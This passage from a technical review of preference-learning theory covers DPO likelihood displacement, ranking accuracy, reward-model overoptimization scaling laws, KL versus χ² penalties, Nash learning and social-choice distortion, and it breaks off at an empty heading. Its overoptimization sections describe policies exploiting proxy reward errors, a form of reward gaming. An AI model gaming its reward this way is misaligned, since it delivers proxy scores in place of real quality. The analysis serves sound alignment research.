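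- With a restricted policy class, DPO may infer a high reward for responses that the data never contain. Huang and colleagues give an example in which this lowers the probability of every response in the dataset.

The 2026 review also describes an argument that the fall is inevitable. Over responses drawn from π_ref, the average of log(π/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If supervised fine-tuning has already fitted π_ref to the preferred responses, they resemble draws from π_ref, so their average log-probability has to fall as soon as the policy changes. Otherwise the argument applies only to the average over preferred and rejected responses together, and the log-probability of the preferred responses can rise if that of the rejected ones falls by more.

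Displacement remains a problem for plain DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses can fall in a 410-million-parameter model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass over the data kept losing probability in each of the next three. The share was 4.21% with SquaredPO, a modified loss that strengthens the pull towards π_ref when a preferred response is losing probability. The practical harm is clearest on tasks where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning.

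A common remedy is to add a supervised term that rewards the model for reproducing the preferred response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and reported little of the usual decline, but did not test whether the decline would have appeared without it. Huang and colleagues prove that adding the term does not fix poor coverage.

### Models that still rank pairs wrongly

Preference-trained models often give the preferred response in a pair a lower probability than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Most of the open models it tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one validation set, four chat models from 2023 and early 2024 scored 40% to 42%, below the 50%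 expected by chance. This is partly because raters tend to prefer longer answers, and every extra token makes a response less probable. When log-probabilities were divided by length, the same models scored 53% to 54%.

Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of a model that optimized the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly. The median over different values of β was 93% to 99% without the correction for length. These figures are probably too high, because they treated unanimity among a few raters as almost certain evidence of preference when it is weak evidence.

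To see why DPO corrects so few rankings, they worked out how far the loss must fall before w becomes more likely than l. If π_ref makes l more likely by a factor of e^c, the loss must fall to −log σ(βc). In the South African example this is 0.626, the loss at which both answers have a probability of 4%. Now suppose w has 300 more tokens than l, each with probability 0.9, and the responses are otherwise equally likely. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to about 0.04, which corresponds to a predicted 96% probability that w wins. If raters prefer w 73% of the time, even the exact optimum leaves l more likely.

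A wrong ranking therefore does not always mean that training failed. DPO aims to raise the odds of w relative to π_ref, but a model can do that on every pair and still rank many pairs wrongly. Chen and colleagues reply that users receive text sampled from π, so π's own probabilities matter more than how they changed from π_ref.

Their training experiment is harder to dismiss. They trained GPT-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Llama 2 7B with DPO, and checked how the models ranked the training pairs. When the Pythia model's held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Further training corrected more, but only well after the model had begun to overfit. A developer who stops at the lowest held-out loss therefore stops far from the exact minimum that the theorems on DPO and RLHF apply to, and long before any margin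 becomes infinite.

Forcing the model to rank answers correctly would not necessarily improve it. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, which is how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers. Once the weights had moved far from those of the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

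## Does staying close to the original model prevent overoptimization?

When the win rate falls while the training score improves, the model is being overoptimized. The usual defence is the KL penalty, which Huang and colleagues proved is too weak to prevent it. Several papers since 2024 have also proved that a learner needs far fewer comparisons with the penalty than without it. These results are compatible because those papers evaluate the learned policy on the penalized objective, while Huang and colleagues evaluate it on true reward.

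### How quality rises and then falls

Shortly before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human raters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's gold score.

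One optimization method was PPO. The other was best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This moves the policy a known distance from π_ref: the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6 for N = 1,000. If s is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

- c₁s − c₂s² for best-of-N,
- c₁s − c₂s·log s for PPO,

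where c₁ and c₂ depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. On this curve, the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. The decline set in later for larger proxies. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

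Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. If the longer answer was better in every training pair, for example, the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy does not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the quality. Picking responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise, but each extra point of proxy score still adds half a point of quality on average.

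Most of their PPO runs had no KL penalty. Adding one had the same effect as stopping early. It changed where training ended but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from π_ref. They caution that this finding may depend on the training settings. Their design also leaves out errors that more data cannot remove, such as those from raters who prefer answers that only look right.

### Later measurements

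DPO shows the same rise and fall in quality, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgments and found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods. A quadratic in s fitted about as well. Correcting for response length did not stop the decline.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. With n comparisons, no policy can gain more than

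σ·√(2·min(KL, log(1 + 2pn))).

Moving further from π_ref therefore doesn't help once the KL divergence exceeds roughly log(2pn). Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that limit by only 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √n and 57.1% for n. A curve in log n fit almost as well, explaining 99.0%, although √(log n) fit better for the larger proxies. Under either logarithmic rule, returns to more data diminish quickly. They used no human judgments and trained no policies, but only selected or reweighted responses from the reference model.

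Their bound levels off but never falls. In the construction that nearly attains it, the proxy score of a response is its average true reward given the data. Every policy's expected proxy score then equals its expected true reward, so optimizing the proxy harder can't reduce the expected true reward. In this idealized setting, a shortage of data would produce only a plateau, and a decline must come from how developers fit and use the reward model.

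### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for fixed datasets. Let e be the reward model's typical error in predicting the reward gap between two responses drawn from π_ref. If one of the two responses comes from a policy π instead, the average error can grow to about e·√C(π), where C(π) is the coverage coefficient. A safe penalty should therefore increase with C(π).

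The KL divergence does not do this, because it averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, whereas C averages the ratio itself. Suppose a policy gives one response 10% of the time, although π_ref gives it once in a million, and otherwise behaves like π_ref. Its KL divergence is about 1.06, slightly less than that of best-of-7 sampling. But C is about 10,000, so reward errors can be 100 times as large as on the data.

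The χ² divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so penalizing it directly penalizes poor coverage. With rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to e^(R/β) times as likely as it is under π_ref. Adding the χ² divergence to the penalty lowers this limit to 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to 11.

Suppose π_ref gives a bad response once in 20,000 tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1 and everything else at 0. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy for this reward model gives the bad response 52% of the time under the KL penalty, but only about once in 2,300 tries with the χ² term.

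The stronger penalty also limits the probability of good responses. In the earlier example, π_ref gives the best response a probability of 1/100. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty lets that probability rise to 99.6%, while the combined penalty stops it at about 9%. Raising it to 99% under the combined penalty requires β of about 0.009. A developer who changes the penalty therefore has to choose β again.

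### χPO

Huang and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO). Write z for π(a)/π_ref(a). DPO treats β·log z as the reward. For the KL and χ² penalties together, the same derivation gives

r(a) = β·(z + log z) + constant.

The constant cancels as before, so χPO uses the DPO loss with z + log z in place of log z, and also limits the predicted reward gap to between −2R and 2R. The KL term can have a small weight, but it has to stay because the χ² penalty alone can push a probability to exactly zero, where the formula no longer holds.

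In the South African example with β = 0.1, DPO had to move the odds to about 5,500 to 1 in favour of the preferred answer. If the two answers keep a combined probability of 10%, χPO moves the odds only to about 43 to 1.

The guarantee covers every comparison policy π at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that χPO learns earns less true reward than π by at most about

e·√C(π) + β·C(π) + e²/β,

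where e² is of order V²·e^(4R)·log(|Π|/δ)/n and V bounds the reward gaps that policies in Π can imply. The middle term is what the penalty costs. The last limits the damage from errors in the reward model. Exploiting them can gain a policy at most about e times the square root of its own coverage coefficient, while the penalty charges β times that coefficient, and the difference never exceeds the order of e²/β. The KL penalty gives no such protection because it can stay small while C grows.

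With the best β, the bound is of order e·√C(π). This is a single-policy guarantee, but the best β depends on C(π), which nobody knows in advance. If the developer sets β in proportion to 1/√n, the bound contains C(π) instead of √C(π).

The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices, pairs drawn from π_ref, a policy class that contains the optimum under the combined penalty, and training that finds the exact minimum. Because of the factor e^(4R), the number of comparisons needed still grows exponentially with the reward range. Pessimistic maximum likelihood has a comparable guarantee for linear rewards, but χPO is much easier to run on a language model.

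DPO has only an all-policy guarantee, and an example shows why. The example has one prompt with four possible responses. A safe response has reward 1/2 and probability 1/2 under π_ref. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparison pairs. One of them has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. The fourth response has reward 0. With probability of about 13%, no pair contains a rare response, and maximum likelihood may then pick the wrong reward function. If it does, at n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO produces the zero-reward rare response 96% of the time, and χPO produces it 0.5% of the time.

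A larger β would help DPO here. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt on which a large β increases the error, and prove that with constant probability DPO's error is at least of order 1/log n, whatever the value of β. Halving this error requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. χPO's error falls as 1/√n in the same problem, so halving it takes four times the data.

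### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of forum posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the win rates are averages over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
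| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At a standard DPO setting, one pass with β = 0.05, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the margin of error. χPO degrades far less than DPO at bad settings. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the two at the same β, where χPO has the stronger penalty and keeps the policy closer to π_ref. A developer who tuned β and stopped training in time would have gained almost nothing from χPO in this experiment. The experiment used only one small model and one task, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

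### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Liu et al. (2024) and Cen et al. (2024) proposed a different remedy, which Huang et al. examine. It adds to the DPO loss a supervised term that rewards the policy for keeping probability on responses drawn from π_ref.

The supervised term comes from a sound pessimistic objective, in which we find the policy with the highest penalized value under the least favourable reward function, with a penalty on reward functions that fit the comparisons badly. This objective is hard to compute for a language model. If we instead choose the reward function first and then the best policy for it, the problem simplifies to DPO plus the supervised term.

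The reversal is safe when the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear rewards meet this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size do not, because a single network of that size generally cannot produce the average of two networks' outputs.

In the four-response example, the class contains only two reward functions. The original objective leads to the safe response, which is worth 1/2 under both. After the reversal, the learner must choose one function, and with a small β the best policy for that function mostly gives the rare response worth 1 under it. If the class also contained the average of the two functions, the learner would choose the average. Both rare responses would then be worth 1/2, and the safe response would keep nearly all of its probability.

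Huang and colleagues use the two-prompt version to prove that the method fails for every weight on the supervised term and every β. They find this surprising because XPO, which uses nearly the same term with the opposite sign to encourage exploration, needs no convexity.

### Faster learning on the penalized objective

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) scores policies by true reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. It proves that for small ε, on the order of 1/(βε) comparisons are enough to come within ε of the best possible score. Earlier analyses gave 1/ε². For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the new bound is 10,000 comparisons instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. The paper also proves that no method can improve on the 1/(βε) rate.

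The gain comes from the penalized objective, on which a policy's shortfall is exactly β·KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the best policy under the penalty. If the estimated rewards are wrong by a small amount e, the log-probabilities are wrong by about e/β. The KL divergence is proportional to the square of that, so the shortfall is of order e²/β. Since e shrinks as 1/√n, the shortfall shrinks as 1/n. Without the penalty, a reward error of e can cause a shortfall of about e.

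Their algorithm collects a batch of comparisons from π_ref, fits a policy, and collects a second batch with that policy. The first batch has to determine the reward of every response π_ref can give, which is a form of all-policy coverage. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* weakened this requirement to single-policy coverage for offline data. Its greedy learner needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons offline, and its online regret grows as log T.

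For bandits with a finite list of responses, two papers from 2026 nearly settle the question, although both assume that the learner sees noisy rewards instead of comparisons. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, studied fixed datasets. For one prompt with A responses, the number of samples needed is of order

A·C/(ε·max(ε, β)),

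up to logarithms. C is here the largest value of π*/π_ref, not the average. The saving over the ordinary rate is a factor of β/ε, which is 10 for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. When β is no larger than ε, there is no saving.

For online learning with A possible responses, T rounds and KL penalty weight β, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved an upper bound on regret of order A·log²(T)/β when β is above about √(A/T), and of order √(AT) when it is below. Their lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors. The logarithmic bound can take a long time to become smaller than √(AT). With ten responses and β = 0.1, this takes more than a hundred million rounds, ignoring constants.

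### From the penalized score to true reward

In the earlier example, π_ref gives the best response to the prompt 1% of the time. With β = 0.5, a learner that used the best penalized policy from the start would have no regret on the penalized objective but would lose 0.93 in true reward every round. Ji, Zhao and colleagues likewise note that logarithmic regret on the penalized objective does not imply good ordinary regret.

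We can convert one guarantee into the other. A policy within ε of the best penalized score has true suboptimality of at most

ε + β·KL(best policy ‖ π_ref).

In this example the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6. To keep the total loss below 0.1, we could allow 0.05 for each term, which requires β of about 0.011. Halving the total loss means halving both ε and β, which makes 1/(βε) four times as large. The fast rate is therefore the ordinary 1/ε² rate when measured by true reward.

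The conversion is much worse for greedy learning because the offline bound for greedy learning contains the factor e^(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This factor is about 10^40 at β = 0.011.

This factor also explains why the greedy guarantee doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' counterexample. When the policy class consists of the optimal policies for a class of reward functions, DPO and offline greedy learning are the same method, so both theorems apply to the same policy. In the counterexample, DPO overoptimizes when β is at most 1/(2·log n). For such values e^(1/β) is at least n², so a bound proportional to e^(1/β)/(βn) is too large to guarantee anything. If we ignore constants and the size of the reward class, the bound falls below 1 only when β is above about 0.19 with a thousand comparisons, or above about 0.09 with a million. At these larger values, the penalty itself can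 noticeably reduce true reward. InstructGPT's best values of β are far below this range.

Better proofs could shrink the exponential factor but not remove it. The lower bound for passive exploration also uses the penalized objective, and greedy sampling fails on its two-response example too. Without an exploration bonus, the number of rounds must therefore grow at least as fast as e^(1/(8β)) in the worst case. The upper bound for online greedy sampling grows as e^(2/β). At β = 0.05 these factors are 12 and about 2 × 10^17, so the number of rounds needed is very uncertain. Optimism online and pessimism offline both remove the explicit exponential. However, C in the offline bound can be as large as e^(1/β), because the best penalized policy may move that far from π_ref.

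### Problems with many steps

When a model searches the web or talks with a user over several turns, it can't fully predict the result of each step. Several papers from 2026 extend the fast rates to such problems, again assuming that rewards are observed. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies online learning when the true function is outside the class of functions the learner uses.

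In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) analysed Q-learning on fixed datasets. This classical method updates its estimate of each action's long-run value one observation at a time. Without pessimism, it reaches the 1/ε rate, but the bound has a factor of e^(H(H+1)/β) for tasks of H steps. With ten steps, this factor is about 60,000 at β = 10 and about 10^48 at β = 1. Adding pessimism removes the factor, and the bound then grows as H⁷.

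Andrew Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, lowered the power of H to 3 and proved that it cannot go lower. The upper and lower bounds match when β is at least 1.4H, which is a very strong penalty. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the total is at most about H. If actions had predictable results, a penalty this strong would keep the best penalized policy from making any sequence of actions more than about twice as likely as π_ref does.

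Liu also shows that a learner without pessimism can fail even when judged on the penalized objective. If many actions are rarely seen in the data and β is below the order of H/log n, this learner can lose a constant fraction of the largest possible reward, while the pessimistic learner does not. For a single decision, the threshold is of order 1/log n, the same as in Huang and colleagues' counterexample. Liu's example needs about n/H possible actions in one situation, and a language model choosing among whole responses always has far more.

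## What happens when people disagree or their preferences form cycles?

Nearly all guarantees for RLHF and DPO assume that a single hidden reward function explains the raters' choices. When raters want different things, the group's preferences may fit no reward function, even if each rater is consistent. If one does fit, the policy that maximizes it may still serve people badly on average.

### How a majority can contradict itself

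Suppose three raters rank three pieces of advice.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into group decisions, call this a Condorcet cycle. A reward function that matched these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. With unlimited comparisons from these raters, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every comparison when the actual split is two to one.

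Tiny changes in the mix of raters then determine what RLHF favors. If the three rankings have shares of 34%, 33% and 33%, A's fitted reward is about 0.03 higher than C's. A policy that only maximizes reward always gives A, although 66% of raters prefer C to A. The KL penalty reduces this effect if β is large enough. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, the trained policy gives A about 38% of the time at β = 0.1 and 75% at β = 0.01.

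*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that under a random model of preferences, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. With only three responses and many raters who rank them at random, a cycle occurs about 9% of the time. Real raters don't rank at random, and a cycle among bad responses doesn't matter if everyone prefers some other response. So the theorem shows that cycles are hard to rule out, but not how often they affect a chatbot's best answers.

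### A policy that no other policy beats

Each response in the cycle loses to another by two to one, but a randomized policy can avoid such a loss. A von Neumann winner is a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of every other policy.

In the example with equal shares, the von Neumann winner gives A, B and C a third of the time each. An opponent that always gives A wins half the time against A, two thirds of the time against B and one third of the time against C, so it wins (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2 of its comparisons. The same holds for an opponent that always gives B or C, and therefore for any mixture of the three. Less balanced policies can be beaten. For example, an opponent that always gives A wins 58% of the time against a policy that gives A and B half the time each.

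In any cycle of three, the winner chooses each response with probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. With shares of 34%, 33% and 33%, it chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 34%, 32% and 34%. These are close to the equal probabilities that equal shares would give, while the reward-maximizing policy always chooses A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a similar example and argue that a policy like the winner better reflects the diversity of preferences.

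A von Neumann winner is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Chen, Zhong and colleagues assumed in 2022 that one exists, and Wang and colleagues point out that one always does if policies may randomize. If one response beats every other by majority, as the highest-reward response does under the Bradley–Terry model, the von Neumann winner always gives that response.

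In the three-rater example, randomizing doesn't make the group more satisfied overall. Whatever response the policy gives, one rater gets their first choice, one their second and one their third. Randomizing only prevents the same rater from getting their third choice every time.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can represent cycles because it doesn't have to give each response a single score. Even with unlimited data, fitted rewards depend on which other responses raters saw, but the preference model's estimate for a pair doesn't.

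Training is then a game between two policies, π and π′, in which the first player's payoff is

P(π beats π′) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β·KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The target is the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy. Munos and colleagues prove that it exists and is unique when β is above zero. Without the penalties, the equilibrium policy would be a von Neumann winner.

Simply training a policy to beat its latest version may never settle down. In the three-response cycle, a policy that leans towards A makes C the best reply, C makes B the best reply, and B makes A the best reply again. The average of all the policies along the way can still converge, but keeping many copies of a language model is expensive. Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, avoids this by pulling the opponent towards π_ref. With a step size η, each step works as follows:

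1. Mix the current policy with π_ref by averaging their log-probabilities, with weights 1 − ηβ and ηβ, and rescale.
2. Compute how often each possible response would beat a response from this mixture.
3. Multiply the mixture's probability of each response by e^(η · win rate), and rescale to get the next policy.

With a suitable schedule for η, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the last policy after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps at β = 0.1 and 800,000 at β = 0.01. The theorem assumes that each step uses exact win rates for all responses, which is impossible for text. The practical version samples one response from the current policy and one from a mixture of that policy and π_ref, and uses the preference model's estimate of the win probability as the reward.

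In a summarization experiment, Munos and colleagues varied the weight on π_ref in that mixture. They used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to judge the results.

| Weight on π_ref in the opponent | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| 0 (the policy plays itself) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (the opponent is π_ref) | 14.8% |

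The best version beat every other model in the experiment. But only five of the twelve Nash-style models tested beat RLHF, and picking the best after seeing the results overstates how well the method works. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't a fair test, because the two approaches relied on different learned models of unknown relative quality. Optimization was also imperfect, since the policy trained only against π_ref beat it less often (94%) than the RLHF model did (99%). The judgments contain a small cycle among three of the models, but it is probably noise because two of its margins are only 0.1 percentage points.

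### Playing against oneself

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a single policy is enough to find a von Neumann winner. In a preference game, both players have the same options, and one player's gain is the other's loss. A standard method for such games has two learners play each other, and their average policies converge to an equilibrium. If both learners start from the same policy and use the same update rule, they stay identical, so one of them can be dropped.

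Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) samples several responses from the current policy and rewards each by the share of the others it beats. For a single decision with 100 possible responses, the theorem guarantees that after about 29,000 rounds, no opponent beats the average policy more than 55% of the time. SPO converges faster when one response clearly beats all others.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. When three groups of raters had combined preferences that formed a cycle over three options, SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while a learner with a reward model typically ended up choosing a single option. When a true reward generated the preferences, SPO matched or beat the learner with a reward model. SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks when they flipped labels at random, because it has no learned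 model to average out the noise. So the advantage of dropping the reward model depends on whether raters actually disagree or the conflicting labels are just errors.

Wang and colleagues extended the theory to tasks with many steps. In their game, each player acts in a separate copy of the environment and raters compare the two results. If the comparison depends only on where each player ends up, each can independently run an existing algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary may change every round. If the whole sequence of actions matters, the players need a more specialized algorithm that keeps every preference model that is consistent with the data.

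### What the data must cover

When a single reward explains people's preferences, pessimistic methods have guarantees that only require the data to cover the policy they are compared with. Huang and colleagues proved that no offline method has such a guarantee for general preferences. Data that covers the von Neumann winner well isn't enough, however many comparisons it contains.

A small example shows why. Suppose π_ref gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C, and raters are evenly split between A and B. Two situations fit these data equally well:

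- A beats C 70% of the time, and C always beats B. Always giving A is then a von Neumann winner.
- B beats C 70% of the time, and C always beats A. Always giving B is then a von Neumann winner.

The coverage coefficient of the winner is only 2 in both cases, but the data don't show which case the learner is in. Any policy the learner chooses will lose to some opponent at least 58% of the time in one of the two cases. If one reward explained the choices, an even split between A and B would mean they do equally well against C. Without that assumption, the learner needs information on how its policy would do against responses that neither its policy nor π_ref would ever give.

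### One reward for many people

When people disagree, developers usually still fit a single reward to everyone's choices, which amounts to using the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. The Borda score of a response is the share of comparisons it wins against responses drawn from the same distribution as the data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses by their Borda scores if data are unlimited and each response can have its own reward. At the best fit, each response's predicted share of wins must equal its actual share, since otherwise changing its reward would improve the fit. The predicted share rises with the reward, so the response that wins most often gets the highest reward. Without a KL limit, RLHF then always gives the response with the highest Borda score.

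*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so the Borda rule picks red. The von Neumann winner is blue, the majority's first choice.

Red may still be the right choice. Nobody ranks it last, and if the three people who favor blue also like red while the other two hate blue, red makes the group happier on average. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability. Critics say such a preference can favor bland answers.

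More awkwardly, the result depends on which responses the developer happens to sample. If red and blue are equally common in the data, red gets the higher reward only when green makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses. For a language model, "green" might be many paraphrases of one weak answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but it requires a measure of how similar two responses are.

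Reward models can also fail because, in practice, they can't set each reward separately. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studied rewards that are linear in known features and proved that maximum likelihood can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. The model uses the same weights for all comparisons, so it may put a negative weight on a feature that every rater likes if doing so helps predict many other choices. A wide range of other loss functions can fail in the same way. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes how to restore the guarantees by adapting a voting rule to linear rewards.

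Some results are more favourable to RLHF. If developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward, responses are ranked by how many majority contests they win, which puts blue first in the colour example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that, when each pair has a label from a single rater, RLHF agrees with pairwise majorities and picks a response that beats all others if there is one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents this as a way to reconcile RLHF's practical success with its failures in social choice theory. It explains only part of that success, because with one label per pair the "majority" is a single person, who in the colour example has a 40% chance of preferring red to blue.

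### How much average utility can be lost

Voting rules like these respond to how many people prefer a response, but average utility also depends on how strongly they prefer it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how much average utility a method can lose. In their model, each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers a to b with probability σ(κ·(u(a) − u(b))), where κ is the choice sharpness. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method obtains with unlimited comparisons, so its best possible value is 1.

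Some loss is unavoidable when each person makes only one comparison. Suppose κ = 5 and 20% of people have utility 1 for response A and 0 for every other response. The remaining 80% have utility 0 for A and 0.1 for every other response. The first group's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their probability of choosing A only four times as far from 50% (by 0.49 instead of 0.12). Since the first group is a quarter the size of the second, the two effects cancel and every comparison is an even split. The data therefore don't distinguish A from the other responses. A has an average utility of 0.20 and every other response has 0.08, so with many responses the learner almost always picks one with only 40% of A's average utility.

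Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2)·(1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)),

which is 2.53 at κ = 5. The bound is the slope of the choice curve at a utility gap of 0 (here 1.25) divided by its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1 (here 0.49). It approaches 1 as κ approaches 0, because the curve is then nearly straight and strong preferences count in proportion. If people choose their least preferred response over their favourite 1% of the time, κ is 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

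| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about κ/2 | At least about κ/2 |
| Nash learning | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about κ, at most of order κ² | Can grow exponentially in κ, or without any bound |

Nash learning achieves exactly the best possible guarantee because its policy wins at least half the time against every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. Since the choice curve lies between two straight lines, this win rate means the Nash policy's average utility is lower than the highest by at most a factor equal to the ratio of the lines' slopes.

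RLHF can do much worse with a KL limit. Suppose again that κ = 5, and that 97% of people have utility 0.2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The other 3% have utility 1 for B and 0 for A and C. C makes up 99% of the responses in the data, so the rewards of A and B depend almost entirely on how often they beat C. B wins 3.6% of those comparisons, mostly because of the 3% who prefer it, and A wins 3.2%, so B gets the higher reward. If π_ref gives A and B about half the time each and almost never gives C, the KL limit prevents RLHF from choosing C, and it picks B. The average utility is 0.03 for B and 0.19 for A, so the distortion is above 6. A similar example with κ = 10 gives a distortion of about 500. When the two responses in each pair aren't drawn independently, Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large for any κ.

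### When RLHF does nearly as well

The example depends on a mismatch, since C dominates the comparisons but π_ref almost never produces it. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when raters compare responses drawn from π_ref itself. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for RLHF that limits the size of the fitted rewards. In a representative range of KL penalties, distortion is of order κB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between any response's frequency in the data and its probability under π_ref. For fixed B, distortion therefore grows roughly linearly with κ rather than exponentially. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is of order κ, within a constant factor of the best possible.

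Given this reply, the exponential example matters much less for a developer who collects comparisons of outputs from the model about to be trained. InstructGPT was close to that case, because most of its comparisons came from the supervised models. Developers who reuse a public dataset or someone else's reward model have less reason to expect the comparison data to match their model. Even then, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Nash learning still has a better worst-case guarantee, but that alone is little evidence of which method does better on typical data.

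### What average utility leaves out

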